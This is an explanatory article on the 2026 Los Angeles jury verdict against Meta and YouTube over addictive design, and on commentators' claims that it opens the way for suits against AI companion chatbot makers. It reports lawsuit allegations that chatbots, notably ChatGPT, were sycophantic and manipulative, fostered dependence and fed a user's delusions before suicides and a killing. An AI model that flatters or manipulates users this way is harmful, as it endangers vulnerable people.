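# What the Meta and YouTube addictive design verdict means for AI companion chatbot lawsuits

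## What did the Los Angeles jury decide, and whom does the verdict bind?

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta, which owns Instagram, and YouTube, which Google owns, had been negligent in the design or operation of their platforms. It awarded $6 million to a young woman who had used both since childhood. It was the first US social media addiction case to reach a jury. Within days, The Nation and other commentators argued that the verdict opens the way for lawsuits against the makers of AI companion chatbots. A companion chatbot is an AI system that people use as a friend, partner or confidant, whether its maker sells it for that purpose or as a general assistant. The commentators argued that these systems, like social media feeds, earn money by keeping people engaged, partly by simulating attachment to the user.

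The Los Angeles jurors answered questions about one woman and two companies, Meta and YouTube. Their findings bind nobody else, and both companies have appealed.

### Kaley's case

The plaintiff, from Chico, California, was 20 at the time of the verdict. Court papers identify her only as K.G.M., and her lawyers called her Kaley at trial. The lawsuit dates from July 2023, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era* (2026). Kaley testified that she started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9, according to Huamani and Ortutay's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (2026). Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) gives the Instagram age as 11. Either age is below 13, Meta's minimum for an account.

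She told the jury that as a child she was on social media "all day long". At school she would run to the bathroom to check how many likes her posts had, and she found it hard to concentrate on anything else. She withdrew from friends and family, constantly compared herself with other people, and altered her selfies with beauty filters. She developed depression and body dysmorphia, a fixation on slight or imagined flaws in one's appearance.

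Kaley's lawyers, led by Mark Lanier, blamed the design of the platforms, including endless feeds, videos that play automatically, constant notifications and beauty filters. They called the result a "digital casino". They left out the posts and videos themselves because Section 230, a 1996 US law, shields online services from liability as publishers of content that other people supply. The court told jurors to disregard the content Kaley had seen.

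Much of the case at trial rested on internal Meta documents. According to one, the company had to "bring them in as tweens" to win with teenagers. According to another, reported by Michigan Public, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to return to Instagram as to rival apps. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, replied from the witness stand that safety had always been a priority, and asked why people would keep using a product that gave them a bad experience. Under an addiction claim, the explanation is that compulsive users come back whether or not the experience is good.

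Outside the courtroom, Arturo Béjar, a former engineering leader at Facebook, gave a similar account of the features in Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed*. He said that engineers designed infinite scroll and autoplay to increase the time people spend, and that nobody asked what harm a feature itself might do. The article also describes a small Carnegie Mellon University study in which participants spent about 21 fewer minutes a day on social media sites when a browser extension removed such features. This is some evidence that the features increase the time people spend on the sites, but not that the time makes people ill, which is the link the defence put most of its effort into disputing.

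Meta's lawyers pointed to Kaley's turbulent home life and to medical records that indicated emotional and physical abuse. They said none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause of her troubles. YouTube's lawyers argued that YouTube is closer to television than to a social network. They also said Kaley had watched less as she grew older and had averaged about one minute a day on YouTube Shorts, its short-video feed with infinite scroll. The Shorts figure counts against her because Shorts is the part of YouTube most like the feeds she complained of. But the figure covers only the period since 2020, when she was already in her mid-teens, and she described compulsive use that began years earlier.

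Kaley had also sued TikTok and Snap, the owner of Snapchat. Both settled before the trial for sums they did not disclose.

### The seven questions

Kaley's central claim was negligence: a failure to take reasonable care that harms someone to whom the defendant owed that care. She also claimed failure to warn, which makes a company liable for not telling users of a danger that it knew about or should have known about. The jurors received a separate form for each company, with the same seven questions on both. In substance, Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) runs as follows:

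1. Was the company negligent in designing or operating its platform?
2. Was that negligence a substantial factor in harming K.G.M.?
3. Did the company know, or should it have known, that the platform was dangerous, or likely to be, for a minor who used it in a foreseeable way?
4. Did it know, or should it have known, that users would not see the danger?
5. Did it fail to give an adequate warning?
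6. Would a reasonable platform company have given a warning, or instructions for safe use?
7. Was the lack of a warning a substantial factor in harming K.G.M.?

The jurors answered yes to all seven questions for Meta and to all seven on Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — YouTube* (2026). They heard about five weeks of evidence and argument and deliberated for more than 40 hours. A California civil verdict requires only nine of twelve jurors to agree. Huamani and Ortutay reported that ten consistently sided with Kaley on liability and two consistently disagreed.

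Under California's "substantial factor" test of cause, the defendant's conduct must have contributed to the harm in more than a trivial way, but it need not have been the only cause or even the main one. Much of Meta's defence therefore disputed a point that Kaley did not have to prove. A juror could accept everything the company said about her home and still answer yes to the second question if they concluded that Instagram had made a bad situation noticeably worse.

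The jury judged the companies' conduct, and no question on either verdict form concerned a defective product. Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who presided, had dismissed the strict product liability claims long before trial. Strict product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product whether or not it was careless. One kind of defect is a design defect, a danger in the product's planned design that exists in every copy. Press accounts often describe the Los Angeles case in these terms, as the lawyers' rhetoric encouraged them to do. The jury did not decide whether Instagram is a "product". Chatbot makers and plaintiffs have also fought over whether chatbots are products.

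The form also allowed Kaley to recover damages on either of two grounds, with a yes to question 2 or a yes to question 7. If an appeals court threw out the finding on negligent design, the finding on the missing warning might survive, although the court might order a new trial on the amount because the jurors set a single figure for both. The warning finding rests on question 3, which concerns danger to a minor, so the jurors were not asked what a company should tell an adult.

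### Six million dollars

The jurors awarded $3 million in compensatory damages, which are meant to cover the plaintiff's losses. They assigned 70 percent of the responsibility to Meta and 30 percent to YouTube.

The court's *Verdict Form — Compensatory Damages and Claim of Punitive Conduct* has one line for Meta and one for YouTube, and the two had to add up to 100 percent. It has no line for Kaley's family, TikTok or Snap. Meta's 70 percent is therefore its share of the blame divided between the two companies, not an estimate of how much of Kaley's illness came from Instagram.

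The jurors used the same form to decide whether Kaley could receive punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to punish reprehensible conduct and deter others from repeating it. She had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that each company had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud". That standard is higher than the "more likely than not" of an ordinary civil claim. The jurors found that she had met it against both companies. After hearing further evidence, they awarded punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube, according to Mealey's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026).

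| | Meta | YouTube | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of responsibility | 70% | 30% | 100% |
| Compensatory damages | $2.1 million | $0.9 million | $3 million |
| Punitive damages | $2.1 million | $0.9 million | $3 million |
| Total | $4.2 million | $1.8 million | $6 million |

The punitive award against each company equals its share of the compensation. The US Supreme Court has grown suspicious of punitive awards that are ten or more times the compensation, and these awards are far below that ratio. The companies have more to gain by challenging the finding of malice than the amount.

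### Whom the verdict binds

A jury verdict settles a dispute between the parties. Because jurors decide facts and give no reasons, it sets no precedent (a ruling on a point of law that other courts must follow). Another jury could hear similar evidence and find for Meta.

For now, Meta and YouTube can still contest the same points against the next plaintiff. California courts sometimes stop a party from reopening an issue it has already lost, but only after a final judgment, and a judgment under appeal is not final for that purpose. The verdict does not bind a chatbot company that took no part in the trial. Meta and Google have their own chatbots, but the jurors answered no questions about them.

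The verdict matters to other cases because Kaley's lawsuit was one of many in a Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP), in which California groups related cases from different courts before a single judge. The judge and the lawyers choose a few of these cases for bellwether, or test, trials, where both sides learn how a jury responds to the witnesses and documents. They use the results to estimate what the remaining cases are worth.

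In March Scientific American counted roughly 1,600 such cases in California. Sunil (2026), in *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit*, reports more than 3,300 in the state courts by June and around 2,400 in a parallel group before a federal court in California, along with a surge of advertising for new plaintiffs after the spring verdicts. The two state totals may rest on different counting methods, so they may not show a true doubling. The number of cases explains why the companies care about a $6 million loss. If each of the 3,300 state plaintiffs had won what Kaley won, the companies would owe about $20 billion. That is not a forecast, because some plaintiffs have weaker evidence than she did and others are parents whose children died. But bellwether trials are meant to make such estimates possible, and no jury figure was available before March.

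Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, compared the situation to the tobacco lawsuits, in which one verdict could open "the floodgates" for many more. The comparison is about pressure to settle, not a legal duty. A chatbot company faces that pressure only to the extent that the people who would try its cases see them as similar to Kaley's.

Unlike the jury's verdict, a published opinion from the California Court of Appeal would bind every trial court in the state on the points of law it decides, including courts that hear chatbot cases. Courts elsewhere could treat it as persuasive. The US Supreme Court has final authority over Section 230 and the First Amendment because both are federal law. An appellate opinion would affect thousands of cases if it decided whether a court can judge a platform's design separately from its content, but it would help few other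 people if it held only that the evidence about Kaley was sufficient.

### Judge Kuhl's ruling and the appeal

Both companies first asked Kuhl for judgment notwithstanding the verdict and for a new trial, according to Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google’s Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), a press release from a law firm that represents Kaley. In a judgment notwithstanding the verdict, the judge discards the jury's decision because the evidence could not support it.

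Meta argued that Kaley had been addicted to other people's content, not to the platforms, and that Section 230 therefore defeated her whole claim. Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* reports the motion. YouTube's lawyers relied on free speech, arguing that likes, notifications and curated feeds are expression and that Kaley had "directly targeted speech" by attacking them. They also disputed the punitive award, arguing that nothing showed YouTube had believed its service was harming young people and carried on regardless. *Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether in Addiction Liability Case* (2026), a local news report, covers the hearing on 4 June.

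Kuhl refused both requests on 9 June. She held that Section 230 does not cover the companies' own design choices, and noted that the jurors had repeatedly been told not to consider content. She wrote that there was substantial evidence that Kaley had been "harmed by the design features of Instagram, regardless of any of the content". She also rejected the First Amendment defence and found ample evidence for the punitive damages, according to MLex's *California judge declines to overturn social media addiction verdict* (2026).

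Kuhl's refusal to grant a new trial is significant because a California judge deciding such a motion may reweigh the evidence and disbelieve witnesses the jury believed. She had watched the whole trial and could have ordered a new one if she thought the jury had clearly got it wrong. But neither the verdict nor her legal reasoning is binding precedent for other trial judges.

Meta filed its notice of appeal first, as ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026) reported on 10 July. YouTube filed its own on 13 July. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) explained that a notice of appeal only starts the process and that the lawyers would set out their arguments in later filings. No decision had been reported by early December 2026. The wait does not suggest trouble for either side, because civil appeals in California often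 take well over a year.

The likely shape of the argument is already visible. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University and a longtime defender of Section 230, listed four possible grounds for Scientific American:

- Product liability law grew up around physical products and physical injuries.
- Kaley's earlier trauma muddies the proof of cause.
- The First Amendment protects editorial discretion.
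- Section 230 should cover design as well as content, because in practice nobody can separate them.

The second ground is probably the weakest on appeal, because appellate judges generally defer to a jury on evidence and causation. Another law professor, Gregory Dickinson of the University of Nebraska, told the magazine that this deference is the plaintiff's biggest advantage. He thinks her lawyers will have a harder time persuading the court to accept the distinction between design and content.

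Kaley's testimony shows why it is hard to separate a service's design from its content. Autoplay works the same way whatever the next video contains, so a court can discuss it without discussing any video. A beauty filter is Meta's own tool. But Kaley also said that she kept comparing herself with other people, and she was largely comparing herself with what they had posted. Goldman calls the attempt to separate content from the way a service gathers and delivers it "illusory". Kuhl instructed the jurors to make that separation, but the verdict form does not record whether they managed it. The Court of Appeal will have to decide whether the law requires more than the instruction.

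### The trials that followed

The Los Angeles proceeding has produced one verdict so far, but a bellwether programme works best with several, since a single jury may be unusual. The next two teenagers whose cases the court selected either settled or dropped their claims, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026).

The second Los Angeles trial got only as far as jury selection, which began on 28 October 2026, and ended without a verdict because every defendant settled. The plaintiffs were S.J., a 16-year-old from Illinois, and K.D.B., an 18-year-old from Mississippi. Both said they had started on YouTube as early as age 3 and on the other platforms at around 9, and blamed autoplay and infinite scroll for compulsive habits that led to depression, anxiety and eating disorders. TikTok and YouTube had already settled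 with them. Meta settled with S.J. days before the trial and with K.D.B. on 30 October. Snap, the last defendant, settled with both on 2 November, as Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026) reported. Lanier, who also represented these plaintiffs, told CBS News that the jury would have found the companies' conduct "reprehensible" (*Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial*, 2026).

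The federal cases have gone much the same way. The first school district due for trial settled with all the companies. Meta had also appealed on Section 230 without waiting for a trial. Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins* reported that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, dismissed the appeal in August because Section 230 can provide a defence to liability but not immunity from being sued. The trial, on claims by state attorneys general, opened days later and ended on 26 August when Meta settled, for $17 billion according to Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The only other jury verdict against Meta that spring came in New Mexico, a day before Kaley's, and rested on consumer protection law.

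The companies may have settled because they expected juries to keep finding against them, or because they thought it cheaper to pay a few test plaintiffs than to put their executives and internal documents before another jury while the appeal was open. The size of the payments would help distinguish these explanations, but reports of the individual settlements give no figures. Some of the selected plaintiffs also dropped claims, which suggests that not every case was as strong as Kaley's. A settlement decides no question of law and establishes no fact, so the later cases have added nothing that a court could cite against a chatbot maker. Lawyers estimating what a jury might award for addictive design still have only one Los Angeles figure, and it is under appeal.

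## What do The Nation and others say the verdict means for AI companions?

Commentators applied the first verdict to chatbots without waiting for a second, and some had discussed chatbots even before the first. Six days before that verdict, *Columbia Journalism Review*'s *Get Ready for More Big Tech Lawsuits About Design, Not Content* (2026) predicted that the same legal theories would next "take on generative-AI chatbots, a realm where speech questions still linger".

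### The case that the verdict carries over

*A Landmark Suit Against Meta and YouTube Opens the Floodgate* (Futrelle, 2026), published in The Nation on 27 March, made the fullest version of the argument. Futrelle called the verdict a "legal proof of concept" because the jury had treated psychological harm from addictive design as a personal injury that people can sue over. He expected many of the cases after Kaley's to concern AI companions, whose harms "can be even more severe and insidious". He wrote that few things move young people as strongly as the feeling of love, and that a chatbot can imitate it well enough to hold a vulnerable user. He cited several deaths and some recent studies as evidence. He also argued that most people who form such attachments do so by accident while using a general assistant such as ChatGPT, so the risk extends beyond customers of companion apps.

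Futrelle qualifies his claims about the verdict's legal significance with "if the verdict survives appeal". This condition does not affect what he wrote about the chatbots themselves.

A day earlier in Futurism, Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Big Court Defeat Has Huge Implications*, was more reserved. She posed the link as a question and wrote that lawyers were already testing the "same core argument" against AI companies. The chatbot suits concern anthropomorphism, the human-like manner that makes a chatbot feel like a friend or lover, rather than infinite scroll and beauty filters. She attributed the accusations of recklessness to the lawsuits. She also noted that social media users mostly see what other people post, whereas a chatbot's output comes from the company's own system, which she thought could make things harder for the AI companies.

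In American University's *What does the Meta and YouTube Ruling Mean* (2026), Derrick Cogburn, a professor who studies internet governance, said the legal theory behind the verdict was "even stronger" against chatbots because their makers have no third-party content "to hide behind". The lawyer Justin Daniels and the privacy consultant Jodi Daniels called the implications for AI "immediate and existential" in Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Cases Rewrite Playbook, Sidestep Free Speech Shield* (2026).

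The Los Angeles jury did not decide whether the platforms were defective, though Harrison Dupré and the Danielses both wrote that it had found them defective. A chatbot plaintiff who brings a strict product liability claim therefore cannot cite the verdict as a finding of defect.

On the day of the verdict, the legal nonprofit Tech Justice Law declared in *The Jury Has Spoken* that companies must answer for the foreseeable consequences of their design choices, whether they run social media platforms or build generative AI. Its director, Meetali Jain, said this should hold "regardless of the specific tech product". The group has a direct interest because in November 2025 it filed seven suits over ChatGPT with the Social Media Victims Law Center, the firm that represents Kaley. Batt (2026), the group's legal fellow, was more cautious than Jain, writing in *Platform Design Litigation Yields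 Historic Verdicts Against Meta and Google* only that the outcome "may also have implications" for chatbot cases. She added that AI companies could still blame other events in a plaintiff's life, as Meta did, although that defence had just failed before one jury.

In April, Frances (2026) interviewed two fellow psychiatrists, Joe Pierre and Joe Simpson, for *The Psychiatrist's Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI* in Psychiatric Times, and wrote that the verdicts "may help set a precedent". Simpson expected plaintiffs to argue that chatbot makers failed to warn users and withheld what they knew. He also considered a claim of undue influence, which would argue that the chatbot dominated a person so much that they could no longer decide freely. He thought this claim would be harder to win, because the influencer has to gain something from the decision and he could not see what a chatbot would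 gain. He expected the companies to reply that heavy chatbot use was a symptom of an illness that had arisen on its own.

Pierre mistakenly described the two spring verdicts as the first of "thousands of lawsuits" over chatbots; those thousands are social media cases. He counted "at least 10" known chatbot suits at the end of 2025, too few to create the kind of settlement pressure that Meta faces.

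### The argument in five steps

Taken together, these authors offer an argument with five steps, each of which needs its own evidence.

1. Psychological harm from addictive design is now an injury for which courts can award damages. This needs an appellate ruling, since the jury settled the matter only for Kaley.
2. Companies design companion chatbots to keep people engaged and emotionally attached. This needs design records, or experiments in which particular features make people stay longer or grow more dependent than they intended.
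3. The companies knew the risks. This needs internal documents or published research from before the plaintiff was harmed.
4. The harms can be worse than those of social media. Individual tragedies show how bad an outcome can be, but a comparison also needs to show how often such outcomes occur among users of each.
5. Juries will therefore find chatbot makers liable too. This needs judges who let the claims reach a jury, and proof in each case that the design harmed that particular person.

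The authors do not all commit themselves to every step:

| Step | Futrelle | Harrison Dupré | Tech Justice Law | Frances and colleagues, April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Injury | Asserts, subject to appeal | Implies | Implies | Imply |
| 2. Design | Asserts | Reports as an allegation | Asserts deliberate design, without mentioning attachment | Report as an allegation |
| 3. Knowledge | Asserts | Reports as an allegation | Asserts that the harm was predictable | Report as an allegation |
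| 4. Worse harm | Asserts | Makes no comparison | Makes no comparison | Make no comparison |
| 5. Liability | Implies | Implies | Implies | Suggest, with "may" |

Nobody states the fifth step outright. Futrelle's closing remark that "the lawyers are just getting started" is a prediction about lawsuits, not about who wins them. Dov Grunschlag, a lawyer, came closer in an interview with Frances in *New Addiction Lawsuits May Be Best Bet to Tame Big AI*. He said that juries' reactions to the social media cases "could well be predictive" of their reactions to AI companies, though he acknowledged that using social media is not the same as using AI.

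### Lawyers who had doubts

Stegmaier and Alexander (2026), in *Changes Are Coming*, questioned the first step from the defence side. They argued that someone who feels bad about themselves because of a chatbot has not suffered an injury in the traditional sense. But they did not expect this objection to stop many cases. They thought a court that had stretched the law to allow suits over software design would be unlikely to reject a claim because the trauma was psychological. They expected "dominos" to fall across the software industry. Their objection also has little force where the user died, and by Pierre's count seven of the ten people in the early chatbot suits had died by suicide.

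Daniel Lyons, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, raised a free-speech objection that applies even to cases about deaths. *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability* (Lyons, 2026) discusses a mother's suit, since settled, against the companion company Character.AI over her son's suicide. Lyons argued that the alleged harm "flows entirely from what the chatbot said". If so, the claim punishes speech even if the lawyers call it a design claim, and it has to pass strict scrutiny, a constitutional test that few restrictions on speech survive. Lyons did not discuss the Los Angeles verdict, but he and Cogburn both start from the fact that the chatbot produces its own words. Cogburn concludes that the company has lost its usual excuse, while Lyons concludes that the plaintiff is suing over words.

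R Street Institute's *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech* similarly warns that a rule exempting "design" from speech protection could exempt everything, because almost everything an AI system does reflects some design decision. The think tank did concede that a developer who markets a chatbot as a companion may find it harder to disclaim responsibility when people come to rely on it. That concession helps plaintiffs who used a companion app more than it helps the larger group Futrelle worries about, people who grew attached to a general assistant.

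The plaintiff also has to name a specific defect, according to Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* (2026), which applies the spring verdicts to an insurer's claim that ChatGPT practised law without a licence. Kaley's lawyers could point to autoplay, a single feature that a company can switch off. "Anthropomorphism" covers many separate design choices, from a chatbot's tone to its memory of past conversations, and a plaintiff would have to say which of them a careful company would have made differently.

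### Three senses of "opens the way"

Other courts do not have to follow the verdict, whatever Futrelle and Frances meant by "precedent", so it does not open the way for other cases in the strictest sense. Even among the social media cases, a state verdict does not typically have a direct effect on the federal ones, according to Gulf Times' *What comes next after the social media trial verdicts*. The appeal could produce binding law, but that law might equally go against chatbot plaintiffs.

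The verdict is better described as a "proof of concept" because it gave other lawyers a trial strategy that has worked once. Bond (2026) traced the strategy's history for NPR in *Verdicts against Meta and Google may bring a new era*. In 2017 the lawyer Carrie Goldberg sued the dating app Grindr for a man whose former boyfriend had used fake profiles to send hundreds of strangers to his home. She argued that Grindr had made a defective product, but lost at every level because of Section 230. In 2021 an appeals court let a similar argument proceed against Snapchat, over a filter that displayed a user's speed and that families blamed for fatal car crashes. Kaley's lawyers won damages with this approach.

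Lawyers suing chatbot makers can follow the same sequence: base the claim on features, survive the motion to dismiss, obtain the company's internal documents and show them to a jury. *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation*, by the law firm Boies Schiller Flexner, called the social media litigation "not a perfect template" but "an important preview". The firm thought Section 230 would be a weaker defence for AI companies than for social media companies, even if Meta wins its Section 230 appeal, because a chatbot generates its own text. The strategy could therefore still work against a chatbot maker even if it fails for Kaley on that ground.

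In the third sense, the verdict is a signal of what juries may do. Goldman (2026), in *Comments on the Jury Verdict*, called the trial "just one datapoint" and noted that the jury was not unanimous, but still expected plaintiffs and regulators around the world to "feel emboldened". I. Glenn Cohen of Harvard Law School, interviewed for Harvard Gazette's *Social media firms lost two bellwether cases, but future remains unclear* (2026), suspected that the lawyers had chosen to begin with an unusually strong case, but thought the award would still serve as an "anchor" in settlement talks over weaker ones. In Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Verdicts Spur Online Product Safety Reassessments* (2026), the lawyer Amy Mushahwar concluded from the verdict that generative AI platforms need both safety policies and the engineering and measurements to prove those policies work.

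Critics of the verdict also expect the theory to spread. Mike Masnick warned in Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) that lawyers would turn it "against everyone", including small websites. Bond reported that the credit rating agency Moody's had already counted more than 4,000 pending cases over allegedly addictive software, against 166 companies. One plaintiff sued the betting sites DraftKings and FanDuel the day after the Los Angeles verdict, with help from a law firm that had worked on the social media litigation. Lawyers rarely prepare such a case overnight, so the suit shows that they already had faith in the theory, as did the lawyers who filed the ChatGPT suits in November 2025. The verdict therefore did not start the chatbot litigation, though it may bring more cases and raise the price of settling them.

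### The tobacco comparison

Many of these writers compare the technology companies to cigarette makers, though not always for the same reason. Futrelle's comparison is that the tobacco companies knew about the harm, made cigarettes addictive anyway, and hid what they knew. He thinks the evidence of concealment is "even more explicit" for AI. His best example is a set of internal Meta standards that allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, a passage Meta removed only after Reuters asked about it. His other examples are weaker evidence of concealment. He writes that OpenAI released GPT-4o, the model at the centre of many of the suicide cases, after a week of safety testing, and that it later dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filings. The short testing period is evidence of haste, and the mission statement is in a public document. To match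 the tobacco case, a company would have to have found that its chatbot harms people and hidden that finding from its users.

Frances uses the tobacco comparison mainly to argue that lawsuits can restrain an industry when politicians will not. He says a $200 billion "legal judgment" and the regulation that came with it helped cut adult smoking in the US from 43 to 12 percent. But as Brown (2026) explains in *Will the Meta-YouTube Verdict Be Big Tech's Big Tobacco Moment?*, that money came from a 1998 settlement with state attorneys general, not a verdict for an individual smoker. The closer parallel for chatbots would be a suit by a state. On 1 June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, according to Stan (2026) in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*.

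Harrison Dupré only reports that some people called the verdict a "Big Tobacco moment", and Tech Justice Law did not use the comparison in its statement.

Calvert (2026) collected objections to the verdict in *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict is Troubling*. The columnist David French wrote that a social media site delivers speech, not a drug. The legal scholar Erwin Chemerinsky observed that all media try to keep their audience, as novels and television series do with cliffhangers. Grunschlag told Frances that the plaintiffs in the social media cases use part of the difference between platforms and drugs against the companies. They argue that the platforms are worse than tobacco because they are addictive "by design" rather than by nature.

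In Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbots Raise Risks of Opioid-Style Litigation Over Suicides* (2026), the lawyer Hayden Miller preferred to compare the chatbot lawsuits with those over opioids. Opioid makers also once seemed safe from lawsuits, with government support and strong legal defences. But the 64 cases consolidated in 2017 grew to more than 3,000, many of them brought by states and local governments, and several companies went bankrupt. Miller accepted that Section 230 and the need to prove cause remain "significant hurdles" for chatbot plaintiffs. The opioid cases also suggest that a legal theory can cost companies a great deal before higher courts have ruled on it. Stegmaier and Alexander note that early rulings for the plaintiffs forced some very large settlements, and that some state supreme courts later rejected the theory behind those rulings. Oklahoma's overturned a $465 million award.

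## Which chatbot lawsuits have been filed, and what have courts ruled?

Plaintiffs have been suing chatbot companies since October 2024, 17 months before the Los Angeles verdict. As of early December 2026, there were no reports of a court finding such a company liable for harm to a user, or of such a case reaching a jury. Most of the record consists of allegations, and most rulings concern procedure.

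| Date | Event | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Megan Garcia sues Character.AI and Google | Allegation |
| May 2025 | A federal judge lets most of Garcia's claims proceed | Ruling on the claims |
| 26 August 2025 | Adam Raine's parents sue OpenAI | Allegation |
| 6 November 2025 | Seven more suits against OpenAI | Allegation |
| December 2025 | Two estates sue OpenAI over a murder-suicide | Allegation |
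| 7 January 2026 | Character.AI and Google agree to settle with Garcia and other families | Settlement |
| 3 February 2026 | A California judge coordinates 12 ChatGPT cases | Ruling on procedure |
| 25 March 2026 | Los Angeles verdict against Meta and YouTube | Verdict |
| 13 April 2026 | A federal judge refuses to halt one of the murder-suicide cases | Ruling on procedure |
| 29 April 2026 | Families of school shooting victims in Canada sue OpenAI | Allegation |
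| 1 June 2026 | Florida sues OpenAI | Allegation |
| 2 September 2026 | 30 more suits over the Canadian shooting | Allegation |
| 14 October 2026 | Eight states and four private plaintiffs sue OpenAI | Allegation |
| 23 October 2026 | Texas sues OpenAI | Allegation |
| November 2026 | A family's suit against Google over Gemini reaches federal court | Allegation |

### The cases that came before the verdict

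Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024. He had been using Character.AI, an app on which people talk with invented characters. Garcia sued in federal court in Florida that October, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Her lawyers, from the Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law, have called it the first US wrongful death suit against an AI company. By November 2025 the judge had let most of Garcia's claims go forward, and the two organisations represented five more families with claims against Character.AI.

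Matthew and Maria Raine filed the first wrongful death suit against OpenAI on 26 August 2025, over their son Adam, who had died by suicide that April at 16. Edelson PC (2026), the family's law firm, says his death followed months of conversations with ChatGPT. *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (Watwe, 2025) lists claims for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. On the day of the filing, OpenAI published a blog post about safeguards it hoped to improve, including easier access to emergency services. OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT caused Adam's death.

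On 6 November the Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California state courts on behalf of six adults and one teenager. Four of the seven had died by suicide. The lawyers alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that the model was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative", as Fortune (2025) reported. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user.

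The same lawyers then asked for a single judge to take over their seven cases and the Raines' case. Their petition, which accompanies San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), lists the features that they say OpenAI designed to make users psychologically dependent:

- a lasting memory that stores intimate personal details
- human-like mannerisms that convey empathy
- heightened sycophancy
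- a persistent push to continue the conversation
- availability at any hour, which can displace human company

This addictive design claim is much like Kaley's but concerns different features, and the lawyers made it more than four months before her verdict. They compared the spread of chatbots to that of "social media products" and said both had grown without oversight. But only two of the eight cases, those of Adam Raine and 17-year-old Amaurie Lacey, concerned minors. Unlike Kaley, the plaintiffs in the other six would have to persuade a jury that OpenAI owed adults similar care.

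Two more suits arose from one crime. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, at their home in Connecticut and then killed himself. In December 2025 the bank that administers Adams's estate sued in San Francisco, alleging that ChatGPT had fed Soelberg's delusions about her. Its lawyers described Adams as "an innocent third party who never used ChatGPT" (Collins, O’Brien and Ortutay, 2025). Later that month the administrator of Soelberg's estate, Emily Lyons, sued OpenAI in federal court.

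### The Character.AI settlement

Character.AI, its two founders and Google agreed to settle with Garcia before a jury could hear her case. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they agreed "in principle", without admitting liability, and did not disclose the terms. A court filing of 7 January 2026 recorded the agreement. The judge dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or ask to reopen the case.

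The defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to ABC 17 News, bringing the total to five. The families' lawyers had counted six Character.AI cases in November. About a week after the settlements, Character.AI and the Social Media Victims Law Center promised in a joint statement to keep working together on young people's safety.

The settlement ended the case in which a judge had gone furthest towards accepting the plaintiffs' theory. No appeals court reviewed her ruling, and no jury heard the evidence. Plaintiffs suing OpenAI can cite the ruling as an example, but they have no finding that Character.AI's app was defective or caused a death. Character.AI has since declared bankruptcy, as Dupré reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026).

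This settlement came 11 weeks before the Los Angeles verdict, so the verdict cannot have caused it. The approaching trial may have put some pressure on the defendants, but there is no direct evidence that it affected the timing or terms of the settlement. Google was a defendant in both disputes, and the Social Media Victims Law Center represented plaintiffs in both. In a January list of California cases to watch, Crowell expected the Los Angeles trial to start on 27 January and described similar litigation against OpenAI as "just beginning".

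### What this means for the "floodgate"

By the day of the verdict, families and estates had filed at least 19 suits: six against Character.AI, the 12 ChatGPT cases that a California judge had grouped together, and Lyons's federal case. Kentucky had also sued Character.AI in January. Futrelle's "floodgate" was therefore open before the verdict, and one group of cases had already settled.

The plaintiffs also shared a law firm with Kaley. Her lawyers founded the Social Media Victims Law Center in 2021 to bring product claims against social media companies, and the firm turned to chatbots while her case was awaiting trial. In their petition, the lawyers said they had been investigating harm from chatbots since July 2024 and were looking into "dozens" of further claims. Many of the suits filed after the verdict may therefore have been in preparation before it.

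The verdict may still have persuaded more people to sue or more lawyers to take their cases. The number of cases in the California proceeding is a rough test of this.

### The coordinated ChatGPT cases

Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court granted the lawyers' petition on 3 February 2026, creating JCCP 5431, the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. He listed 12 cases from Los Angeles, San Francisco, Alameda and San Diego. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) put the number at 13. The thirteenth may be Taylor Rose Knowlton's case, which the lawyers had added to a spreadsheet but Murphy left out because he had seen no sign that they had given proper notice.

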